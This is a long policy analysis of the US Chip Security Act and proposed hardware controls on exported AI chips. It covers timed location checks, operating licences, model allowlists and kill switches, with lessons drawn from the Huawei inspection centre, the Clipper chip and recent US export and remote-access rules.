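"Explicitly forbids" is too strong. Because the clause uses the word "direct", it prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to require kill switches, but it does not say that the Secretary may not require them. Elsewhere, the same amendment lets the Secretary choose whether to require "enhanced" mechanisms after the later studies. Read literally, the clause would not apply if the Secretary chose a kill switch at that stage, because the Act would not have directed that choice. A court might well decide that Congress meant to rule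 out kill switches altogether, but Congress could have written a ban in fewer words.

The clause also applies only to this Act. Another provision of the amendment preserves all the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export law, and a later Congress could pass a different rule. The clause does not restrict manufacturers either, so the Act would not stop Nvidia from adding an operating licence to its chips for commercial reasons or at officials' informal request.

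The clause covers model allowlists, at least on the ordinary meaning of its words. A chip that won't run an unlisted model has lost some functionality, so the Act could not be read as requiring an allowlist. With workload verification, a chip that only reports which model it is running still works normally, so the clause would not cover such reporting unless it weakened the chip's security.

### What a timed reply can prove

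The only listed method that involves the chip itself is the timed check, or "ping", in which a trusted server measures how long the chip takes to return a signed reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The signal has to go out and back, so the chip's greatest possible distance is:

distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

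A reply that takes 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables do not run in straight lines and both the chip and the network equipment take time to respond. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, since a radio link can carry a signal faster than fibre, which would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres.

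Suppose a buyer has declared that its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the server is in nearby Singapore. Hong Kong is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal would need at least 26 milliseconds to travel there and back by fibre, and more than 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum. If a chip's reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Hong Kong or anywhere else in China.

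The same reply locates the chip only roughly. The circle has a radius of 1,000 kilometres, covers about three million square kilometres and includes both Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, so the chip could be in Malaysia or Indonesia. A reply within one millisecond from a closer server would place the chip within 100 kilometres of that server, and checks from several servers would narrow the area to where their circles overlap.

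Slow replies are harder to interpret. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from southern China or from a Johor data centre with a congested connection. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer, so the method suits detecting smuggling. Its weak point is the chip's key, because if smugglers extracted the key and put it in a computer in Singapore, the reply would show the key's location while the chip worked in China.

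None of this lets the server control the chip. A location check alone is fail-open, meaning that a chip that fails to answer keeps running. Under Huizenga's amendment, the rules could require a report to Commerce's export-control bureau after the owner had reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Officials might then investigate the people and companies involved or refuse further exports. Stopping the chip would require a separate function, such as an operating licence.

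Timed checks require the chip to exchange messages with a server that the American authorities trust, which is awkward for a military or intelligence data centre with no outside connection. Such a buyer would have to persuade the Secretary to accept audits instead.

### Can chip makers do it?

The American chip industry has disagreed about whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises a November interview with *MIT Technology Review* in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying of tracking in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can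 do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

Foster wants the bill to pass and is the only named witness to these conversations, so his account would be weak evidence by itself. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its location software. This supports his account, because a company that thought tracking was infeasible would hardly require it.

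The trade group's objection may still have some merit. The group represents many companies, and some of them may not have Nvidia's software. Software that works in a cooperative customer's data centre might also fail against a smuggler who controls the machine and wants to deceive the software. Foster's account, as Newsroom America reports it, does not make clear whether Nvidia was confident that its software would work against such a smuggler.

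The drafts allow for the possibility that some techniques may not work. They call for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, and the June amendment first gives Commerce 210 days to report on which mechanisms would work and what they would cost. The amendment also bars reading the Act to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. If timed checks didn't work, Commerce could count chips instead.

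*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which some firms, unlike the trade group, backed the bill and rejected the claim that it would hamper American sales abroad. Supporters argue that reliable tracking would let exporters sell sensitive chips to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that the chips would end up in China.

Nothing in this dispute shows that remote shutdown or a model allowlist is feasible. Foster's November account concerns only measures against smuggling.

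### Does tracking lead to control?

A state could accept that the Act contains no kill switch and still worry about what follows it, partly because location checks and operating licences need much of the same equipment. A chip that answers timed checks has a protected key, runs firmware signed by the manufacturer, and communicates with a distant server. An early form of operating licence, like the one CNAS suggested adding by firmware update, could use all three. The Act would also let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, which anyone deciding which chips to license would want.

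This overlap helps more with building a kill switch than with building an allowlist. To enforce an allowlist, the firmware would also have to detect disguised models. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, and a location register would not help solve it.

Critics also point to the study of further mechanisms. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* reads the original bill as pointing towards mechanisms that would check a chip's workload or change how it functions, either by slowing it down or through a kill switch. The bills of May 2025 largely support this reading. They required a study of both subjects and obliged the Secretary to impose whatever the study found appropriate. The bills mentioned "illicitly acquired" chips, but a function for disabling those would have to be in every chip, including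 those sold to honest buyers, because nobody can know at the factory which chips smugglers will later obtain.

Huizenga's June text supports the critics much less. It no longer mentions workload verification or changes to functionality, and it drops the open-ended reference to foreign policy objectives. But the study must still cover "any other method" that the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. That could bring back workload reporting, which the Secretary could then choose to require.

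A further argument is that each smuggling case will create pressure for stronger controls, and such cases have already helped the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on it a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government reported that the indictment had given the effort new urgency. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, justified the bill by citing repeated Chinese espionage, theft and diversion. According to Marketplace, a scandal in December over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the chip bills another push. Huang told senators that month that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

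Pressure from these cases improved the bill's chances of passing, but the bill grew milder as they accumulated. Between May 2025 and June 2026, its drafters doubled the first deadline, accepted audits in place of location checks, made later mechanisms optional and added the clause on kill switches. Lawmakers who wanted to be tougher on China mostly turned to the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop the sale of the best chips instead of controlling them after delivery. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", a demand that location checks would already satisfy.

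Supporters can fairly reply that tracking does not automatically lead to control. Under the June text, the Secretary would have to complete another study, judge a stronger mechanism appropriate, and decide to require it despite the clause on kill switches. Manufacturers would then have to build it. The original bill had fewer barriers, because a finding by the Secretary would have automatically triggered a requirement. The fear that tracking would lead to workload control was therefore reasonable in the summer of 2025, but the 2026 texts support it less.

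This reply reassures Americans more than foreign buyers, because officials in Washington would make every one of those decisions. Companies, experts and the public could comment on the rules, but a buyer state would have no vote. Its only protection is that the June amendment would apply any enhanced requirement when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a country. A state that disliked a new rule could decline to order more chips, and the rule would not cover accelerators already running in its data centres as long as they stayed with the same user. Those accelerators would still depend on firmware updates that only the manufacturer can sign.

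## Can a buyer trust a chip that someone else can control?

A buyer has two reasons to distrust a chip that someone else can control. Someone may have secretly added a control to the design, at the factory or in the firmware. A known control, such as an operating licence, may be stolen or used against the buyer. Inspection makes a hidden control less likely but cannot rule it out. A known control is easier to judge because the possible damage depends on what its signing key can approve or stop.

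### Looking for a hidden control

An inspection can prove that a backdoor exists but can't rule one out. The inspector could miss a backdoor, and the search covers only certain chips and one version of the firmware.

A hidden circuit is hard to find partly because it can be so small. One of the security blocks that Petrie designed would take up about one two-millionth of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Most of that block does the cryptography that checks licences, so a hidden circuit that only waited for a trigger could be even smaller.

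Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a statistical sample of the finished chips. Both steps need the manufacturer's help, because an inspector has to know which circuits belong there. The Chinese researcher whom Ma and Wu cited on the H20 complained that this information is secret. Imaging destroys the chip, so a buyer cannot image the chips it will use. If someone had altered 1% of the chips, a buyer who took apart 100 would still have a 37% chance of missing all the altered ones. To cut that chance to 5%, the buyer would have to destroy about 300.

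Ansari thinks states are more likely to compromise a whole production run by inserting a backdoor during design, packaging or fabrication. Every sampled chip would then contain the backdoor, but it would be hard to recognise. If the designers had put it there, the chip would match its plans.

Firmware is easier to copy and study than circuitry, but the manufacturer keeps the source code closed and can replace the firmware after an inspection, so an inspection that finds no problems covers only the version inspected. Some researchers recommend published designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, for the part of a chip that enforces rules. Anyone could then read the design, but a buyer would still have to verify that the delivered chips matched it.

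### What Britain learned from inspecting Huawei

Britain spent a decade on a similar problem. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 to examine the Chinese company's equipment for British telephone and internet networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say over what they examined. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

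In 2019 the centre completed 42 product evaluations and four in-depth studies of operators' networks, and it ended the year with 39 staff, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). Its staff could read Huawei's source code, whereas buyers of accelerators normally cannot read their vendor's.

Reading source code helps only if the same code is running in the network. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes the NCSC's aim that the centre that inspects Huawei's code should routinely be able to show that the program installed in British networks matches one built from the source code it holds. Nine years after opening, the centre had confirmed such a match for eight product builds, and each confirmation still required a custom project. Huawei also supplied five versions of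 its 5G base station to four operators and issued patches that changed much of the code, so the inspectors often had to start again.

Inspectors found many faults in Huawei's equipment, including weak cryptography, default passwords and errors that could let an outsider crash it. One set of flaws in 2019 was so serious that operators had to take extraordinary action, and Huawei's repair introduced another major fault. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. That is only limited reassurance, because attackers can exploit accidental flaws just as easily as deliberate ones, and a careful saboteur would disguise sabotage as a mistake.

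The official assessment became less favourable over time. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security. Two years later, the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* gave "only limited assurance", and the board had not raised that level by 2020. The equipment had not necessarily deteriorated, because when the number of reported flaws rose again in 2019, the NCSC attributed this to the centre's growing effectiveness and its study of some badly written components.

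Inspection did bring practical benefits. The NCSC understood the equipment well enough to direct Huawei to make specific repairs. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) states that Huawei fixed every flaw the centre reported in 2020, although the board saw no overall improvement in quality.

American sanctions then undermined the arrangement. Huawei had to replace American components, and the NCSC doubted that it could give sufficient assurance about some of the resulting products. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying those products. The sanctions also covered the centre, because it belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, until Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move it into a new company. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had published no annual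 report on the centre since 2021, though the centre was still working.

A state that wanted to inspect accelerators in this way would need dozens of scarce specialists, as well as the manufacturer's source code, chip designs, and cooperation through every update. The British experience suggests that the state would find many flaws and have some power to get them fixed, but would not be able to certify that the chips were clean.

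### What attestation proves

Remote attestation could quickly confirm that the installed software matches software someone has inspected, a task that took the British centre years. A valid report shows that a genuine chip is running a particular firmware file, signed by the manufacturer. If a laboratory the buyer trusts has studied that exact file, the buyer knows the findings apply to its own chips.

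A valid attestation report does not show that the firmware is harmless, because a manufacturer could sign a malicious version just as it would a harmless one. Attestation also does not check the chip's circuits, so a chip with a hidden circuit for cutting its own power could still report its firmware correctly.

This limit follows from the feature's purpose. Ansari notes that the H100's protections were designed for cloud computing, where several customers share one company's machines. Attestation lets a customer check that the cloud company has not tampered with the machine, and both trust Nvidia. A state that distrusts Nvidia, or fears what Washington could order it to do, would be relying on Nvidia's own signature to check Nvidia's honesty.

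The report is also worthless if someone extracts the chip's key, because that person can then forge reports. Ansari points to Intel's SGX, a technology for protecting programs from the machine's owner, in which researchers repeatedly found serious flaws. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, raises the same problem in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, which notes that the draft Chip Security Act did not specify how anyone would verify a chip's location once its protected hardware had been compromised.

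### What an isolated data centre protects against

A state that can't prove its chips are free of hidden functions can still cut them off from the outside world. Military and intelligence agencies often keep computers "air-gapped", with no connection to the internet. A shutdown command can't reach an air-gapped chip, and a chip that secretly recorded its work would have no easy way to send the recording out.

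Isolation does not stop a timer or trigger that is already inside the chip. It also fails if staff carry in a malicious update, though they have time to examine the update first and can refuse it. Isolation does not protect against a fail-closed licence either.

Suppose a defence ministry runs 1,000 accelerators in an isolated hall, each with a licence for 30 days of full-time use, and the supplier's government then quarrels with the ministry.

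- **Day 0.** Staff load new licences from a storage drive.
- **Day 12.** The supplier's government orders the key holder to stop signing. No message reaches the hall, and the chips continue to work normally, with 18 days left.
- **Day 20.** A courier takes the chips' latest random numbers to the key holder, as usual, and returns without licences.
- **Day 30.** The allowances reach zero and all 1,000 chips stop.

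Nobody sent a command, so there was nothing for the ministry to block.

The effect on the ministry depends on details that a buyer might overlook in a contract. In Petrie's design the allowance counts operations instead of days, so the ministry could run its chips at half speed from day 12 and make the remaining 18 days' allowance last 36 days. But the allowance also returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, and the old licence can't be reused, so a power cut on day 13 would stop the hall 17 days early.

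How long the ministry can keep using its chips after a refusal also depends on the renewal schedule. If it renews only when a licence is about to expire, a refusal at a random moment leaves it with 15 days on average. If the key holder agrees to daily top-ups, the ministry always has almost 30. A buyer would want the longest licence possible, but a long licence also gives a thief longer use of stolen chips. Petrie's licences would last only days, with satellite links or hand-carried drives as a backup if the normal connection failed.

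A location check couldn't reach this hall either, but the chips would carry on running.

### Nvidia's argument against kill switches

The ministry in this example knew about the licence and agreed to it, so the licence is not a backdoor. Nvidia still opposes built-in controls of this kind, and its August 2025 statement is the best-known security case against them. Nvidia argues that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could turn off machines that many people depend on. The company says its GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems.

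The main technical argument against a kill switch is that it creates a single point of failure. Security engineers normally add several layers of protection so that one mistake cannot bring down a whole system, but misuse of a kill switch would be enough to do so. Nvidia adds that governments and companies hurried to remove Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in ordinary processors, when researchers discovered them, so on this view it would be strange for a government to order a new flaw.

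Nvidia compares a hardwired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be driving. It rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature, arguing that such features are optional and the phone's owner controls them. It recommends instead open software for diagnostics, monitoring and updates, used with the customer's knowledge and consent.

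Nvidia is right that no secret backdoor is a good one, but that doesn't count against a licence written into a contract. Its objection about single points of failure still applies when the control is public. So does its comparison to a car dealer who keeps a remote control, since a driver who knows about the remote control can still be stranded.

Nvidia's argument also applies to the signing key it already holds. Its GPUs accept firmware signed with that key, so anyone who held it could approve firmware that disabled the chips. Buyers of today's chips therefore already depend on one company's key, but the risk is smaller than with an expiring licence because a chip keeps working unless its owner installs the new firmware.

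Petrie's design has thousands of security blocks, and an attacker who wants to unlock a stolen chip must defeat most of them. This redundancy makes the lock hard for the chip's owner to break, but it doesn't protect the owner from whoever holds the key.

### What went wrong with the Clipper chip

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the American government announced in 1993. The chip strongly encrypted telephone calls but kept a way for the police to decrypt them. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how it worked. When the chip was announced, Blaze was a researcher at AT&T, the only company to make a full product with it.

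Every Clipper chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing its serial number and the key for that call, locked with the chip's own key. A police wiretap would record this block along with the conversation. Officers would take the serial number to the two agencies, get the two halves of the chip's key, and combine them to unlock the key for the call and listen. The chip at the other end was supposed to refuse any call that arrived without a valid block.

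Blaze found in 1994 that the test for a valid block was too weak. It relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could exploit this to make encrypted calls that other Clipper chips accepted but the government could not read. Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, also found attacks on the design.

By Blaze's account, this flaw shut the government out but did not let strangers in. Opponents of chip controls often describe it inaccurately. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law writes that it allowed unauthorised access through the government's backdoor, and Nvidia says that flaws could let malicious parties tamper with the software. An equivalent flaw in an allowlisted chip would let the owner run unlisted models, which would be a problem for whoever imposed the list but not for the buyer.

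Another part of Blaze's account supports Nvidia better. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw, partly because the government would have had to guard a growing database of users' keys, a very attractive target for eavesdroppers. The other reason was that Clipper needed special hardware at a time when software could encrypt for almost nothing, and AT&T's device cost more than $1,000.

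The American government also offered an export bargain like the one CNAS later proposed for AI chips. Companies needed a special licence to sell strong encryption abroad but could export Clipper products freely. By the end of the 1990s the government had abandoned this approach and relaxed the export rules. Clipper's commercial failure is only weak evidence about AI chips, because its customers could use cheap software instead, while a state that refuses a controlled accelerator cannot replace it with software.

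### Which objections apply to which control

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that the tracking mechanism required by the Chip Security Act could create security risks. American, allied and other customers receive the same accelerators, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where governments and armies keep their chips. An attacker might also use the mechanism to disable the chips, which could endanger lives in hospitals that had no backup. Older chips could keep their flaws even after the rules changed. TechNet, an American technology trade group, adds that hurried security features may give attackers more targets, and that foreign governments may believe the United States can see into their systems even if no user data leaves the country.

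The Center for AI Safety replies that a timed location check needs little new technology. Nvidia's chips can already prove their configuration to a distant server, and a software update could add the timing. The check would reveal a chip's position to within about 50 miles, but nothing about its models or data. The software could not slow the chip or turn it off. Data-centre operators already record each GPU's power use and temperature, which can reveal more about its work than a rough location does.

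The reply is convincing about disabling chips. The opponents' warning about a kill switch relies on the further mechanisms that the original bill told officials to study, not on location checks. An attacker who broke into the location software would still need another flaw to reach the firmware that runs the chip. But any extra software that handles outside messages can contain such a flaw. The bill's supporters partly accept this. A document from Senator Tom Cotton's office says that "no tool is foolproof", though it is discussing smuggling.

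The reply is weaker on privacy and consent. The Center for AI Safety says that companies would hold the data and tell the government only about suspected diversion, but the drafts would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each covered chip's location and user. A list of how many accelerators a foreign defence ministry has and where they are is sensitive, even at 50 miles' accuracy. The Center for AI Safety also quotes Nvidia as accepting "software features, controlled by the user", but omits the word "optional" from the start of Nvidia's phrase. A check that American law requires is not optional, and neither is the location software that Nvidia itself now requires of neoclouds outside the United States.

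The table compares location checks with the two stronger controls.

| What goes wrong | Location check | Operating licence | Model allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders read the records | They learn roughly where chips are | They learn which chips are in use | They may learn which models a state runs |
| A thief takes the signing key | The thief can fake a chip's location | The thief can keep unlicensed chips running | The thief can approve models, or block them |
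| A government coerces the key holder | Chips keep running | Chips stop when their licences expire | Chosen models stop, or all of them |
| Someone destroys every copy of the key | Chips keep running but cannot prove where they are | Chips stop permanently | Every model stops when the list expires |

Most of Nvidia's objections therefore apply to licences and allowlists but not to location checks. These objections may soon matter in practice, since Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs.

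In Petrie's licence design, someone who steals the key can run chips without permission but cannot use it to shut down other people's chips. To do that, an attacker must interrupt the supply of licences, by destroying the keys or cutting the connection for longer than a licence lasts. Petrie's remedies include keeping backup copies of the keys in different places, though each extra copy gives thieves another target.

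A stolen allowlist key would be dangerous for a buyer. Suppose the hospitals, tax office and army of one country all use chips that run only the models on the same signed list. The key holder must be able to withdraw a model, so the chips have to accept a new list that replaces the old one. A thief who signed an empty list and got it to the chips would block every model on them at once. A data centre cut off from outside networks would be safer, because its staff would have to carry the false list in.

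Coercion would be simpler, because the key holder would only have to withhold a signature. If a government forbade the next signature, the list of permitted models would expire everywhere on the same date, even in isolated data centres, and working chips would not be allowed to run any model.

Good engineering can reduce the risk that someone steals the keys. Petrie suggests keeping them in specially protected hardware, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to approve each signature. These measures don't protect a buyer from a lawful order to the key holder, unless the parties who approve signatures answer to different governments.

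## How much say does the US already have over the use of exported chips?

The United States already has considerable say over who uses American AI chips abroad, but very little over which models the chips run. It relies on export licences, sales terms and penalties. None of these depends on a lock in the chip, so the chips still work if a data centre breaks the rules.

### How an export licence follows a chip

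American export law still applies after a chip reaches its buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control arm of the Commerce Department, regulates re-exports from one foreign country to another. It also regulates "in-country transfers", in which a chip gets a new user or a new use without crossing a border. These rules cover even accelerators that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because TSMC uses American technology to make them. A Malaysian company that wants to sell its accelerators to another company, even one in Malaysia, may therefore need permission from BIS.

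Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the buyer's ownership as well as its location. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied. The legal note *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the requirement covers Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

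A licence can also require the buyer to check who else uses the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. According to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the exporter must confirm that no barred user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. The importer must vet its own customers, including those that only rent computing time.

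A buyer who breaks the rules risks civil fines, restrictions on its business and criminal prosecution, according to *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis from China's Fudan University. General Prohibition 10 also bars anyone who knows of a violation involving a chip from taking part in transactions involving that chip, so a company that only services the machines could face penalties if it knows of the violation.

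Read strictly, such a rule could make it illegal to keep using a chip that is already installed. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the BIS guidance of May 2026 added that genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had, "until further notice". This assurance strongly suggests that BIS thinks it has the power to make them stop.

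The US can also put a foreign company on a trade blacklist, and other governments may help make the blacklist effective. According to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026), Malaysia advised data centre operators on 24 November not to host, lease space to or serve seven blacklisted companies, including Megaspeed of Singapore. A blacklisted company could therefore lose the building and electricity it needs to run its chips, even though the chips still work.

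All these powers depend on someone noticing a breach. Maxwell Roberts of the think tank IAPS, whom Fudan University cites, argues that BIS would find it hard to verify what Chinese buyers do with their H200s.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

For years, Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced AI chips could still rent them abroad. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export (Wiley, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). The New York Times reported one such arrangement in Johor, Malaysia, where a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

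The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, largely closes this route. Under its first part, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

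The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s.

The second part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced accelerators to these countries, even for a data centre with no Chinese customers. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore get new chips more easily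 than a Malaysian competitor there.

The rule mostly restricts who can use the chips, not what they use them for. A customer without a parent company in China or another embargoed country can run any model. BIS makes one exception based on the type of work. The first part's licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which products an online shop displays. An operator that relies on this exemption has to know what its Chinese customer is doing with the chips. This is a mild form of workload control, but it covers a whole category of software and doesn't require approval of particular models.

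Suppose a Malaysian company owns 2,000 H200s in Johor and rents 700 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm. Those chips total about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold. Renting the customer 100 more would raise the total to about 12.7 million, so the Malaysian company would first need a licence. This would be true even if it had bought the chips long before the rule existed and none of them had moved. Supplying 400 chips from Johor and 400 from Singapore would still require a licence if the two sites worked as one linked system.

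If the customer was already renting 800 chips before the rule took effect, the Malaysian company has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". In every case it must investigate who directly or indirectly owns its customers. Any new accelerators need their own export licence. A company in Singapore has the same duties.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also puts pressure on governments, warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export-control system. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Singapore's government was discussing the details with American officials and did not condone companies using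 their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026).

Malaysia had a lot to lose by refusing. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that it attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Both governments' responses are good evidence that states that badly want the chips will tolerate American limits on their data centres' customers. They are much weaker evidence about limits on what a government does with its own chips, because the rule barely covers that.

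### How Fleet Intelligence became compulsory

Nvidia added a condition of its own on 30 November 2026, announcing that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. It had introduced the software in 2025 as an optional product. In May 2026, a company blog post still promoted it mainly as a management tool, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Customers could see all their GPUs worldwide in one place, monitor their health and check cryptographically that nobody had tampered with them.

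In the November announcement, Nvidia described the same software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". Nvidia made the announcement two weeks after BIS released the remote access rule, when the company was under heavy scrutiny in Washington over Chinese access to its chips. It also promised to apply that rule worldwide and to continue visiting customers' sites after delivery.

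The software records which GPUs a customer has, where they are, how well they and their host computers are working, and whether they pass the integrity check. Nvidia does not say that it identifies the models the GPUs run. The software is free and open source, so suspicious customers can at least read the code, which they can't do with Nvidia's closed firmware.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is a small number for the industry. The British company Nscale alone has planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. The new requirement will increase coverage, but Nvidia has announced it only for non-American neoclouds, so it does not apply to a defence ministry that runs its own accelerators.

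Some sellers see the software as a way to get chips approved. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that it would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers obtain GPUs. But its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, feared that the export rule could end up "vilifying an entire region" and was unhappy that it put customers who had already passed background checks through another round.

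Nvidia made the software compulsory for one class of customer though Congress had not required it, so a cautious buyer has reason to doubt that Nvidia's current terms will last. But the change concerned reporting, and Nvidia has not announced any function that would stop a GPU from working if its owner removed the software.

### Two plans to license chips worldwide

The US government has twice considered much broader control. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by group of countries, and controlled exports of the weights of some closed models. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that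 it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

Bloomberg reported on 5 March 2026 that BIS was drafting another global system, this time based on purchase size. According to Fudan University, a buyer of fewer than 1,000 GB300s would probably have qualified for a licence exception, which would have let it receive chips without an individual licence if it met set conditions. Larger projects would have needed American approval before anyone could apply for a licence. For more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the recipient would have had to invest in American AI.

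The White House budget office's website listed the draft as withdrawn on 13 March, eight days after it became public, without an explanation. A White House official had told Axios that the draft did not reflect what President Trump had said about export controls.

The Fudan paper treats the smallest purchases as the most worrying, because they fall under a licence exception, which sounds like freedom from control. It predicts that buyers would have to prove that their business existed before October 2022, show where their money came from and disclose their ultimate owners. It also considers a case in which the United States makes location verification, as in the Chip Security Act, a condition of the exception. American regulators could then track the location and operating status of chips at even a small European or Asian research institute. If the chips were moved from their approved place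 or put to an unapproved use, the institute could lose the exception and come under General Prohibition 10.

This is an inference from a leaked draft and a separate bill, not from a published rule. The paper also assumes that the Act would require electronic location checks, whereas later versions would accept audits. Even so, Nvidia has since decided on its own to impose part of what the paper warned about on non-American neoclouds.

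They expected applicants in the middle tier to have to disclose the data centre's purpose, its customers and even the architecture of the models it would run. American officials might also have claimed a right to enter the building and read the operating logs. They thought this would make a data centre in Europe or Southeast Asia something like an American "enclave".

Disclosing a model's architecture is different from needing approval for the model. But if an official can refuse the chips after reading the application, the applicant has good reason to choose a model the official will like. The official would have this influence only once, because the chips could run any other model after they arrived, although switching might break the licence.

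Saif Khan, a former Biden official quoted in the Fudan paper, also criticized the draft. He thought it could help keep technology from spreading but called its requirements "overly broad". He said their global reach raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage in negotiations with allies more than it wanted security. A buyer state could reasonably have the same worry if the United States held the key to a model allowlist.

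The US has already struck similar bargains with willing buyers. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed two Gulf companies, one Saudi and one Emirati, to buy the equivalent of as many as 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That same year, the UAE accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade. However, the US does not hold a key that controls which models the UAE's chips can run.

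### Legal limits and chip-enforced limits compared

An American rule could forbid running a particular model for a ministry, and a chip could block the model from running. The ministry would experience these two restrictions very differently.

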